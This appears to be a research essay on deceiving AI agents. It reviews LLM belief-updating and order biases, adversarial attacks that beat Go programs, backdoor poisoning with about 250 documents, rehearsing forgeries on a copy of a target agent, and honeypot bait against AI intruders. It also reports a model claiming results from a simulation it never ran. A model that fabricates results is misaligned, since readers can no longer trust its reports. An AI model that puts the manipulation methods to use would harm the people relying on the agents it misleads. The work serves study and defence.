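A model can also receive contrary evidence and fail to act on it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested this with conversations in which later information sometimes changed which answer was correct. GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43 per cent of the conversations where it should have changed it, and Qwen3-32B did so in 48 per cent. GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-31B did so in 5 per cent or less, so not all recent models share this fault.

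A model can ignore irrelevant statements and still change its answer when it should. GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer after fewer than 1 per cent of irrelevant statements, compared with 36 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Gemma-4-31B was as steady as GPT-5.1 against such statements, but it did change its answer when that was correct.

A run of earlier judgments can also influence how a model judges the next item. In *AMEL* (2026), models judged items after a series of verdicts that were all positive or all negative. The series pushed verdicts further in its own direction on items that clearly agreed with it, and about twice as far in the opposite direction on items that clearly disagreed. A simple confirmation bias would have pulled both towards the series. The verdicts that did conform to the series were on items the model was uncertain about, which matches Owusu and Feldman's result for anchors.

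Mixed evidence is harder to interpret. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that a Bayesian who only partly trusts a source can become more confident in the hypothesis he already favours after seeing one result for each side, if that mixed pair is more likely under the favoured hypothesis. Suppose an officer puts the odds at 4 to 1 that an enemy is bound for Calais rather than Normandy. He thinks the enemy would let one honest report through and plant one false one 60 per cent of the time if bound for Calais, and 30 per cent of the time if bound for Normandy. Receiving one report for each place then doubles his odds on Calais to 8 to 1. An experimenter would have to know how far a model trusted the reports before calling it biased for doing the same.

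Models' default opinions also affect how they respond to evidence. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025), two copies of a model started from assigned opinions and debated one of twelve topics for five rounds. Most models drifted towards their default view of the topic, usually within a round or two. The default view generally had a stronger effect than the other side's arguments, and the first speaker's opinion usually had the weakest effect.

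A model's default view is a preconception, so Magruder's principle should apply to it. The principle may be easier to use against a model than against a person, because an enemy with a copy of the model can ask it the question beforehand. The British had to use intercepted messages and the movements of Hitler's troops to infer what he expected. Brockers and colleagues shifted one model's default view of climate change by training it on strongly opinionated messages, some of them false. Someone who controls part of a model's training might therefore create a preconception and reinforce it with a later deception.

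These effects need to be distinguished from flattery, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Brockers and colleagues asked models for each opinion twice, once with the statement negated, to identify those that agreed with whatever the prompt asserted. That tendency was usually small too, although it varied between models.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026), models were less overconfident about their own answers when the prompt presented them as the user's. Sycophancy would have made the models more confident, so favouring their own answers must be a separate effect.

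However, models do not necessarily become more confident as they build on their own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) preregistered the prediction that they would, but over five turns the confidence of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, mainly on open-ended questions, where its average confidence fell from about 87 to 78 per cent.

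Language models may sometimes use written reasoning to justify an answer they have already reached. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models' beliefs changed little after step-by-step reasoning, and interprets this as a sign of rationalisation. But the models received no new evidence while reasoning, so a sound reasoner might not have changed its beliefs either. A better test would give the model an answer that is plainly wrong on the evidence and see whether reasoning corrects it.

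### The order of the evidence

Order effects are easier to diagnose because the same independent reports should lead to the same conclusion in any order. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model the same data points in different orders. The model's final state depended on the order, unlike that of the standard statistical method used for comparison.

Several experiments found that early evidence influences language models more than later evidence. The models in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* received equal amounts of evidence for and against a claim. They were generally more likely to keep their original belief when the supporting evidence came first.

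*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved one piece of evidence between four positions in a list. In one group of models, the largest effect of placing the evidence first was about 1 deciban, which multiplies the odds by 1.26 and would raise a model's confidence from 80 per cent to about 83. The model that showed this effect also gave the most accurate probabilities in its group, so good average accuracy does not rule out an order effect.

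Some order effects appear in models but not in people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a task about men and women in various professions that mentioned either the man or the woman first. The order had no significant effect on human participants but large effects on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The test varied the order of the people described, not the order of evidence about one question, so it is less relevant to Heuer's advice.

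Reasoning models seem to be less sensitive to the order of evidence. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) placed false evidence before or after correct evidence and found that the order generally affected reasoning models less, and OpenAI's o3-mini least. Two weaker models, Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, did noticeably better when the correct evidence came first.

Prompts alone have done little to reduce order effects. *CogBias* (2026) measured an order-bias rate of 51 per cent across GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and found that instructions meant to reduce bias hardly changed it. Training may work better. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) penalised a model during training for answering inconsistently when the same evidence was presented in different orders, and the model became more consistent.

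Search engines put the most relevant documents first, and writers often open with their main point, so a language model may have learned to give early material more weight. This is sensible when an honest source chose the order, but when an enemy chose it, order is no longer a reliable sign of importance.

Heuer advised deceivers who need to change a target's mind to open with their strongest evidence, and the experiments suggest that this would work on many language models too. But a deceiver often doesn't control the order in which an agent reads, because the agent's search tool may list his best forgery below other documents even if he sent it first.

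### From a biased answer to a successful deception

In most of these experiments, the model only answers a question. For Daniel and colleagues, a deception must also change what the target does and benefit the deceiver. The negotiation experiments come closest to meeting this standard, because the seller got a better price. The scoring experiment also had a pass mark, but changes in pass-or-fail decisions did not simply follow changes in scores.

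| Model | Average change in score | Change in share of texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | –0.71 | –22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | –0.41 | –14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | –0.27 | –4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | –0.23 | –9 points |

DeepSeek-R1's scores fell slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B's, but only half as many of its decisions changed. A shift in score changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold between two actions, which depends on where the score started.

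A small order effect can change an agent's decision when the agent is close to undecided. Suppose an agent moves the reserves to whichever place it thinks more likely to be attacked. If its estimate for Calais starts at 80 per cent, an effect of 1 deciban makes no difference, because it will guard Calais anyway. If the estimate starts at 45 per cent, the same effect can raise it to just over 50 per cent, and the agent sends the reserves to Calais. A-type deception, which leaves the target unsure what to believe, could therefore allow a small bias to change the decision. It would also make the model uncertain, which is when anchors and earlier verdicts influence it most.

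## Are near-Bayesian learned agents harder or easier to mislead?

A near-Bayesian agent is a learned system that updates its beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, given the model of the world it has learned. Such an agent should resist deceptions that rely on careless reasoning. But if its model of the world leaves out the deceiver, it will reason accurately to the conclusion the deceiver intended, and it may be more confident in that conclusion than a careless reasoner would be.

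### How close current models come

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that they do this by a kind of Bayesian inference that nobody programmed. To predict the next word, a model must infer what sort of document the text comes from, and the examples in the prompt are evidence about that.

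Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models learn from their prompts as a Bayesian would. They showed models up to GPT-4 a series of random outcomes, such as 50 tosses of a weighted coin, and let the models continue it. The tosses a model invents contain no new information, so reading them should not change a Bayesian's forecast on average. Most of the models met this condition over 25 invented tosses but often violated it over 100. An agent that keeps rereading its own notes might also shift its forecasts without new evidence.

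Later researchers compared individual updates with Bayes' rule and found errors in both directions. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that had learned only to predict text. The larger models followed the rule more closely, but all of them updated too little. In the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the logarithm of the odds shifted by about 48 per cent of the correct amount. For such a model, the false camp near Dover, with its likelihood ratio of 3, would count as only 3^0.48, or about 1.7, and would raise the probability of Calais from 80 to 87 per cent instead of 92. A genuine leak with a ratio of 20 would count as about 4, so updating too little weakens the effect of true warnings as well as forgeries.

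The model in *AutoDiscovery* (2025) had the opposite fault, answering as if it had no starting belief. It began with a strong belief, then read 25 facts that supported it and 25 that contradicted it. Combining these with the starting belief by Bayes' rule gave a probability of 74 per cent, but the model answered 51 per cent. Magruder's principle would not apply to such a target. After seeing the camp near Dover, it would put the probability of a landing at Calais at 75 per cent whether it had started at 80 per cent or at 20.

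Telling a language model to follow Bayes' rule does not seem to be enough to make it do so. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), language models judged court cases. The larger ones came moderately close to the correct probabilities, but they still departed from the rule when the prompt told them to follow it.

Training works better. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which models recommended one of three flights to a simulated traveller, who then revealed the right choice. Over five rounds, a good reasoner should learn the traveller's preferences, such as whether price matters more than the number of stops. The researchers trained some models on the correct choices and others on the guesses of a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly.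 The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, no extra training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| The Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

The program's guesses were often wrong in the early rounds, yet the model learned more from them than from the right answers. A guess shows how much one can reasonably conclude from the evidence so far, whereas the right answer may depend on preferences the traveller hasn't revealed yet.

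Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the same models more closely. The model trained on the program's guesses chose the same flight as the program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the one trained on correct choices. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference to either model. They could also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from the activity inside both networks, more accurately in the first. When they copied these estimates from the first model into the second, the second agreed with the program more often. At least part of the first model's advantage therefore came from better beliefs about the traveller.

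A model may still fail to act on what it has inferred. Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models in *BayesBench* and found that larger ones were better at inferring a hidden quantity as evidence accumulated, but this did not reliably improve the forecasts they based on it. A deceiver could therefore change such a model's belief without getting the intended action.

Letting models think at length before they answer has had mixed effects. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' opinions as they reasoned step by step about forecasts, disputed views and submitted papers. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, the higher the model's starting estimate, the more its reasoning tended to raise it. The average effect was small. A 40-point gap between a model's starting estimates on two questions would widen by about 3 points per step. But forecasts were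 less accurate where the effect was stronger. The models received no outside evidence while they reasoned, so a deceiver's report might affect them differently.

The latest results are much better. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models to identify a protein from up to six test results. They invented the proteins and laboratory tests so that the models could not rely on memory. Without written reasoning, the probability each model gave the correct protein was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, the open model Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian.

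A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed to run a simulation, but reported results from one it had never run. Given a tool for running code, it wrote a real simulation and again came close to the ideal. Both models were well behind the best available in late 2026, so a deceiver should not count on a modern agent getting the arithmetic wrong.

Models' answers were less consistent across separate conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions, such as rating a film more likely to score above 95 per cent than above 90. When they asked in separate conversations, they usually found contradictions in more than half of the cases. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma. A staff that consults several copies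 of a model separately may therefore receive estimates that can't all be right.

### What accurate updating protects against

An agent that updates accurately would avoid several of the mistakes that wartime staffs made. It would add up the twenty daily reports that each seemed too weak to mention. It would also give little weight to signs, such as the krypton gas, that are common whether or not the hypothesis is true. It has no career to protect, so it can drop an assessment as soon as the evidence contradicts it, unless its training has rewarded it for standing by its answers.

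Near-Bayesian updating would also make decoys harder to build. Suppose the camp near Dover has eight small flaws, such as too little rubbish or too few tracks, and each is 1.25 times as likely if the enemy is bound for Normandy as if it is bound for Calais. A busy officer would dismiss each flaw as minor and stay 92 per cent confident in Calais. But if the flaws are independent, their combined ratio is 1.25⁸, or about 6. An agent that counted them all would lower the odds of Calais from 12 to 1 to about 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. Imran and colleagues expect that, in general, the better models become at updating, the harder it will be to conceal things from them, because they can infer the state of the world from subtle cues.

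An agent that is sensitive to faint evidence can also be misled by it. Suppose the deceiver, instead of building a camp, plants eight faint signs of an attack on Calais, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25. The busy officer overlooks them and stays at 80 per cent, while the agent counts them and rises to 96 per cent. Faint signs may also be much easier to forge than a camp, since a few radio messages or purchase orders might be enough. A target that uses all the evidence is therefore harder for a careless deceiver to mislead, but easier for a thorough one.

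### When the model has no place for a deceiver

In the protein experiments, the prompt described exactly how each test behaved, and the results were genuine. If someone had secretly switched the samples, the same correct calculation would have identified the wrong protein with just as much confidence. More computing power does not fix a model that leaves out the possibility of such a switch.

Learned systems are prone to being misled because of how they become good at prediction. According to *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a Bayesian predictor adapts fastest, on average, to tasks from the range it trained on. A deceiver looks for the situation in which that average is the worst guide, rather than drawing a task at random from the range.

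A simple example shows how badly correct reasoning can then go wrong. Suppose a sensor takes 100 readings of a quantity whose true value is 10, and every genuine reading is 10. An enemy replaces five of them with 1,000. The mean is

(95 × 10 + 5 × 1,000) / 100 = 59.5

The median, the middle value when one puts the readings in order, is still 10.

Suppose a Bayesian agent has no strong prior view and assumes that every reading is honest, with a typical error of 1. Its best estimate is the mean of the readings, 59.5. The typical error of that estimate is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the agent is about 95 per cent sure that the true value lies between 59.3 and 59.7, even though none of the 100 readings is near that range.

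More data would not correct the estimate. With 1,000 readings, 50 of them forged, the agent would still estimate 59.5, but with three times the precision. A correct starting estimate would hardly help either. If the agent had begun with an estimate of 10 and a typical error of 5, its final estimate would be about 59.48.

The agent can fix this while still using Bayes' rule if its model allows for bad data. Suppose it assumes a 1 per cent chance that any given reading is worthless and could be any number from 0 to 1,000. All 100 readings would have to be worthless if the true value were 59.5, but only five would if it were 10. The agent would therefore be almost certain that the value is close to 10.

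Language models are trained on many texts about forgery, espionage and broken instruments, so they probably have some concept of an enemy. How easily a model is misled still depends on how much weight it gives to the possibility of deception when it processes an ordinary-looking report.

### How much forgery an estimate can stand

Robust statistics is the study of methods that still work when some of the data are wrong. One of its basic measures is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data a forger must control to push the estimate as far as he likes. The next table continues the sensor example with different numbers of forged readings. The "trimmed mean" leaves out the ten highest and ten lowest readings before averaging.

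| Forged readings out of 100 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 59.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 118.9 | 22.4 | 10 |
| 49 | 495.1 | 492.6 | 10 |
| 50 | 505 | 505 | 505 |

One forged reading can ruin the mean, because the forger can make that reading as large as he wants. The trimmed mean fails once he controls more than ten readings, and the median fails once he controls half of them.

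The median resists false readings, but when all the readings are genuine and their errors follow a bell curve, it needs about 57 per cent more of them than the mean does to be equally accurate. A forger can also still influence it slightly. Because genuine readings vary, five false high ones would shift the median by about 7 per cent of a reading's typical error. That is harmless for most purposes, but it could matter to a commander whose decision is finely balanced.

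Methods like taking the median don't help a target whose sources are mostly false. If, as Masterman claimed, the British controlled the German spies in Britain, the median of those spies' reports would have been whatever the British wanted. The calculation also assumes that the forger has to corrupt readings one at a time. If 60 of the 100 readings pass through one relay station, the forger only has to capture that station.

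### Very small errors in the model

In some conditions, a tiny omission can do as much damage as leaving out an enemy. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) summarises theorems showing that arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can produce arbitrarily large changes in the conclusion. Two people who use almost identical models and see the same data could therefore reach opposite views.

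Suppose a gauge with a typical error of 1 shows 10.3172, and the true level is either 10 or 12. Under this model, the reading favours 10 by about 4 to 1. A second model is identical except that the gauge can never show a number between 10.31715 and 10.31725 when the true level is 10. Under the second model, the same reading rules out 10 completely, even though the change affects only about one reading in 26,000 and a few thousand trials would probably not reveal the difference between the models.

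A critic can reply that no sensible person would write such a model, and that whoever made the change would have to know the reading in advance. The theorems describe the worst case and don't show how often anything like it happens. They also don't apply when the number of possible outcomes is limited, as in the Calais example. Bayesian methods are known to be stable in such cases. The problem may not be peculiar to Bayes' rule, since *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) remarks that the brittleness seems to hold more generally.

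Rounding the gauge's reading to the nearest whole number would fix the problem in this example. The altered model would then give a reading of 10 almost the same probability as before, so the conclusion would barely change. But the target would lose whatever it could have learned from the decimals. Owhadi and colleagues argue that, in general, the features that let a reasoner learn a lot from data also make it less stable.

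A deceiver can seldom edit the enemy's model, but a learned network contains many small, unintended errors. A deceiver who can choose the data may be able to search for inputs that trigger them. The theorems don't prove that such inputs exist in any particular network, so the evidence has to come from attacks on real systems.

### Go programs that lose to a weak player

The clearest such attack is on programs for the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by letting it build a ring-shaped group of stones, then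 surrounding and capturing that group.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not detect the danger. It still rates its chance of winning as high long after its position is lost. This matches Whaley's ideal victim of deception, who is very certain and wrong. The attack also worked on other leading Go programs without adjustment, and human experts learned to carry it out.

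KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. One trained the attacker and defender in turn over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case the weakness came from the old design. The researchers trained new attackers against each defended program.

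| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the trap | 92% | 8% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 26% |
| A transformer network | 78% | – |

A second attacker beat the program from the arms race 81 per cent of the time with only 5 per cent of its computing.

Searching further ahead gives the defender only limited protection. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions per move. But another attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against a later version that searched just as deeply.

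Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences are slight to a human player, and each version is about as easy to defend against as the last. The defended programs seem to have learned to counter the particular rings they had seen, but not rings in general.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play. A program that only plays itself faces opponents with the same weaknesses, so its training doesn't correct them. They cite a hybrid of the two types of network as more robust than the older design but still vulnerable. Later work, such as *ResTNet* (2024), has also used hybrids as one defence. As of 2026, no published Go program seems to withstand attackers trained specifically against it.

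These results need care when applied to deception in war, because both players in Go see the whole board and the attacker doesn't falsify any information. KataGo has accurate data but misjudges what they mean. It isn't weighing doubtful reports, so its losses aren't evidence against Bayesian updating itself. They do refute the assumption that a system with superhuman average performance must be hard to fool. Programs for games with hidden information may be better protected, because some of their training methods aim for an equilibrium, which limits what any opponent can gain. Tseng and colleagues suggest that these methods might make Go programs more robust.

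### Poisoned training data

A deceiver can also act earlier, by corrupting the data a system learns from. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included malicious documents. These were meant to install a backdoor, a hidden response that the model gives only when a certain trigger appears. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, though they made up a much smaller share of the largest training set, which was more than forty times the size of the smallest.

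A plausible explanation for the result is that the honest documents never mention the trigger. The 250 poisoned documents would then be the only evidence about it, so even a median of that evidence would match them. The result is surprising if one thinks of training as averaging over all the documents, because 250 among many millions should then have almost no effect.

If this is right, poisoning should be most dangerous on obscure subjects. A few hundred forgeries probably wouldn't change what a model learns about the location of Calais, because millions of accurate documents agree on it. But almost nobody writes about the radio call signs of a particular brigade, so an enemy who published 250 web pages on them might supply most of what a model learns about them. The experiment doesn't directly support either prediction. It installed a simple fault, in which a trigger made the model produce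 gibberish, and it used models much smaller than today's best. Creating a believable false picture of an enemy's forces might take more documents, or different ones.

A preconception planted in this way might go unused for years, and the deceiver can't be sure the enemy will choose a model trained on his documents.

### Rehearsing on a copy

The Go attackers became strong by playing against a frozen copy of their victim. They could see how it would respond to any position they chose, though they could not see its internal workings. When it made a mistake, they could return to the same position and try again, and their earlier attempts did not change how it played.

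No wartime planner could do this with an enemy general. A staff could ask one of its own officers to play Hitler, but this was still guesswork. The British did learn from intercepted messages how the Germans were reacting to a deception, but only after it had begun, when a mistake could already have exposed an agent.

Rehearsing on a copy of an AI agent could greatly improve a deceiver's chance of misleading the real one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one plausible forgery in twenty would mislead the agent, and that the deceiver can't tell which by reading them. With a single attempt, his chance of success is 5 per cent. If he can first try 100 different forgeries on a copy, the chance that at least one fools it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Even if a forgery that fools the copy fools the real agent only 70 per cent of the time, his chance of success rises to about 70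 per cent.

The Go results suggest that an attacker's practice copy has to be close to the real target to work well. The original attacker, trained against the older network, won only 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer program. After further training against the transformer itself, it won 78 per cent, even though the transformer was searching more deeply. Some of the weakness carries over between systems, but an attacker gains much more from practising on the system it will face.

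To copy a language-model agent accurately, an enemy needs more than the model. The agent's instructions, its stored notes and the other reports it has received all affect how it interprets a forgery. An enemy with only the model knows how the agent reasons but not what its priors are. Enemies can obtain any publicly available model, so an armed force that uses one has reason to keep the agent's instructions, notes and reports secret.

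One forgery may also fool a thousand agents at once if they run the same model with similar instructions. Their agreement would then be little better evidence than one agent's opinion. German officers, by contrast, differed in temperament and experience, so a trick that worked on one might have failed on the next.

The defender can also rehearse, using the real instructions and files. But the defender has to find every forgery that works, while the deceiver needs only one. Tseng and colleagues found that it was easy to defend against any fixed attack, but that attackers kept finding new ones. One remedy they propose is a defender that keeps learning while an attacker probes it, so that the copy the attacker practises on soon goes out of date.

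## What happens when the same bait is offered to people and to AI agents?

The Go attackers needed many practice games to find out what would fool KataGo. Network defenders can simply put out bait and see who takes it. Bait is a decoy meant to attract, such as a false password file that sets off an alarm when an intruder opens it. A honeypot is a computer system that serves as bait. Some intruders are now AI agents, so researchers can offer people and language models the same bait and compare the results. In these trials, the defender tries to deceive the intruder.

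### What people did

Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 47 people in *Honeyquest* (2024), of whom 35 were security professionals and 12 took part in hacking competitions. Each item showed text that an intruder might see, such as a list of files or a server's reply. Of the 174 items, 80 were ordinary, 23 contained a real weakness and 71 contained bait. Participants could mark any line as something to attack or as a trap to avoid, or leave it unmarked.

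They attacked the bait in 37 per cent of their answers to items that contained it, and marked it as a trap in 15 per cent. They attacked real weaknesses in 44 per cent of answers. The two attack rates are close partly because much of the bait imitated real weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that it is often impossible to tell bait from a real weakness from the text alone.

They also tested whether bait draws attention away from real weaknesses by showing people the same weakness with and without bait beside it. In 216 pairs of answers, people attacked the weakness 87 times without bait and 68 times with it, a fall of 22 per cent. The test used only five kinds of bait, and only two had a significant effect on their own.

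### What models did

Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave the same 174 items to 21 language models with 8 billion to more than a trillion parameters. They report the results of the study, *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from their employer, the security company Horizon3.ai. The models made 10,962 decisions, which works out to three passes through the items for each model.

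| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the bait | 37% | 78.5% |
| Attacked the real weakness | 44% | 77.6% |
| Change in attacks on real weaknesses when bait was present | –22% | +9.9% (not significant) |

Every model took the bait more often than people did on average. The models' rates ranged from 61 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92 per cent for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

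Models attacked bait about twice as often as people did (78.5 against 37 per cent), but they also attacked far more of the real weaknesses (77.6 against 44 per cent). People were about 1.2 times as likely to attack a real weakness as to attack bait, while models were almost equally likely to attack either. Neither group was good at telling the two apart, and the larger difference was in how readily they attacked. The best check on this would be to compare how often each group attacked lines in ordinary items. People marked something for attack in 44 per cent of their answers to those items, but the white paper gives no such figure for models.

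The white paper advises defenders to make bait obvious, because models attacked obvious password and key files 83 to 100 per cent of the time. It says that people recognised the same bait 46 to 66 per cent of the time. But in the original results, those figures match how often people attacked such files, so obvious bait tempted people too. People attacked a file called passwords.txt in 46 per cent of their answers and marked it as a trap in 49 per cent.

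Kahlhofer and colleagues had published their items and labels in 2024, so some of the models may have been trained on them. Such training would have helped the models avoid the bait, so it is unlikely to explain why they took it.

### Attention and its limits

A person who has found something worth attacking may stop looking, so bait can make him stop before he finds the real weakness. A language model can read a short list in full and mark every promising line, so it can take the bait and still find the real weakness. In the questionnaire, then, the diversion of attention depended on the target being human. But diversion works only when attention is scarce, and it can also be scarce for an AI agent that has to act with limited time or money.

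Suppose one real weakness sits among several decoys that look equally promising, and the target has time to check only some of them. The table shows the target's chance of finding the real weakness.

| Decoys | One check | Three checks | Ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 29 | 3% | 10% | 33% |

Whaley's arithmetic for alternative objectives matches the one-check column, because he assumed the target guesses only once. Nine decoys protect well against a target that can make one check, but not at all against one that can make ten. Decoys still work against a faster opponent, but the deceiver needs more of them or ones that take longer to check.

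Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) provides some evidence of how AI agents respond to decoys. Tracebit sells decoys and describes itself as "naturally biased". It tested seven models as intruders in a cloud computing environment, in 773 runs of up to two hours each. One decoy gave the agent a long decryption task. With this decoy, GLM 5.3 took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of 4, but it still reached an objective in all ten runs. If the limit had been 20 minutes, the same decoy might have seemed to stop most of the attacks.

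When Tracebit used all nine of its techniques together, the agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 without them. After five minutes, none of the 70 runs with the added decoys had reached an objective, while 41 of the other 71 had. OpenAI's Astra was the hardest to stop. It reached an objective in eight of ten runs with the added decoys, but spent 81 minutes on each run instead of 9.

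An earlier and much smaller study, *Perry* (2025), suggests the same. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90 per cent of its commands on decoys. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with them. With so few thefts, that difference could be due to chance, but the agent clearly wasted effort on the decoys.

An agent with a limited budget also has to decide when to give up on a suspicious system. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a choice between continuing an attack and moving on. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the current system is real and an 80 per cent chance that the next one is. If it has 50 steps left, it should move on, but if it has 100, it can attack both. The same level of suspicion can therefore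 lead to different actions, depending on how else the agent could use its remaining steps.

### Naming a trap and taking it

Prinos and colleagues consider their most important result to be that models often recognise bait and take it anyway. When a model's written reasoning mentioned a trap, the model took the bait 73 per cent of the time and avoided it only 20 per cent. Models that recognised traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98 per cent of its reasoning and took 73 per cent of the bait, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised a trap in 10 per cent of its reasoning and took 68 per cent of the bait.

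The models attacked 73 per cent of the bait they voiced suspicion about, compared with 78.5 per cent of all bait. If they had voiced suspicion about half of the bait, they would have attacked about 84 per cent of the rest. Suspicion would then have gone with a drop of about 11 points, which is a weak effect.

Some of the cases may also be misleading. In one of the white paper's examples, Kimi K2.5 called two lines traps and then attacked a third without recognizing that it was the actual bait. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a very old web server version was possibly a honeypot "but worth probing". The original study had classed that version as a real weakness, so the suspicion seems to have been mistaken, and a more cautious intruder would have missed an opportunity.

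The 73 per cent cannot be compared with a human figure, because the people in the original study did not write out their reasoning. They may also have suspected some of the lines they attacked.

The design gave nobody much reason for caution. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered one fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory. It lost nothing by marking bait. Suppose a real weakness is worth 10 points to an intruder who thinks a file is 80 per cent likely to be a trap. If there is no penalty for springing the trap, attacking gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, so a flawless reasoner could write "this is probably a trap" and attack anyway. If the penalty is 5 points, attacking loses 0.8 × 5 – 2 = 2 points on average.

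This doesn't fully explain the difference between models and people, because the original study did not score its participants either. The participants knew that the items contained traps, and some said afterwards that it was better to "mark too much than too little". But four reported an urge to get the answers right, and each answer took time, typically 19 seconds. These pressures may have made people more selective than models.

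If an agent says a file is a trap and opens it anyway, whether it has been deceived depends on how deception is defined. Kahlhofer and colleagues define deception by its effect on what intruders do, so by their definition the agent has been deceived. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) defines it as an attempt to manipulate beliefs in order to influence behaviour. Daniel and colleagues likewise hold that a lie nobody believes is not a deception. On their view, an agent that is sure the file is false and opens it anyway has not been deceived, although the defender still gets an alarm. An agent that thinks the file might be real and takes the risk is more like Crawford's sophisticated target, who guards Calais because it is the better bet.

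The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If an agent takes bait only because nothing discourages it, its designers can penalize it for springing traps, and it should become more careful at once. A penalty would not help an agent that mistakes bait for real files, since it doesn't know which files to avoid.

Tests in which agents can act and then check the result show more clearly whether bait deceives them. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted false secrets in web applications and recorded what two intruders reported finding. Claude Opus 4.8, which had taken 73 per cent of the bait in the questionnaire, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. ARTEX, an attack system that criminals and spies have used, ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs.

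Opus 4.8 may often touch bait and then reject what it finds, because attacking a suspicious file is one way to find out whether it is real. The questionnaire measured only the first touch. The contrast between the two intruders may not be due to the models alone, because the intruders had different instructions and the researchers recorded their reports in different ways.

ARTEX's reports also show more clearly the gap between recognizing a decoy and acting on that recognition. In five of the 30 runs, the report called one item a decoy but presented a planted secret as genuine. In one of these, ARTEX worked out from a failed login that an administrator's password was a decoy, then reported a secret key from the same file. The defender has deceived someone in the full sense, since whoever reads the report will falsely believe that the planted secret is genuine.

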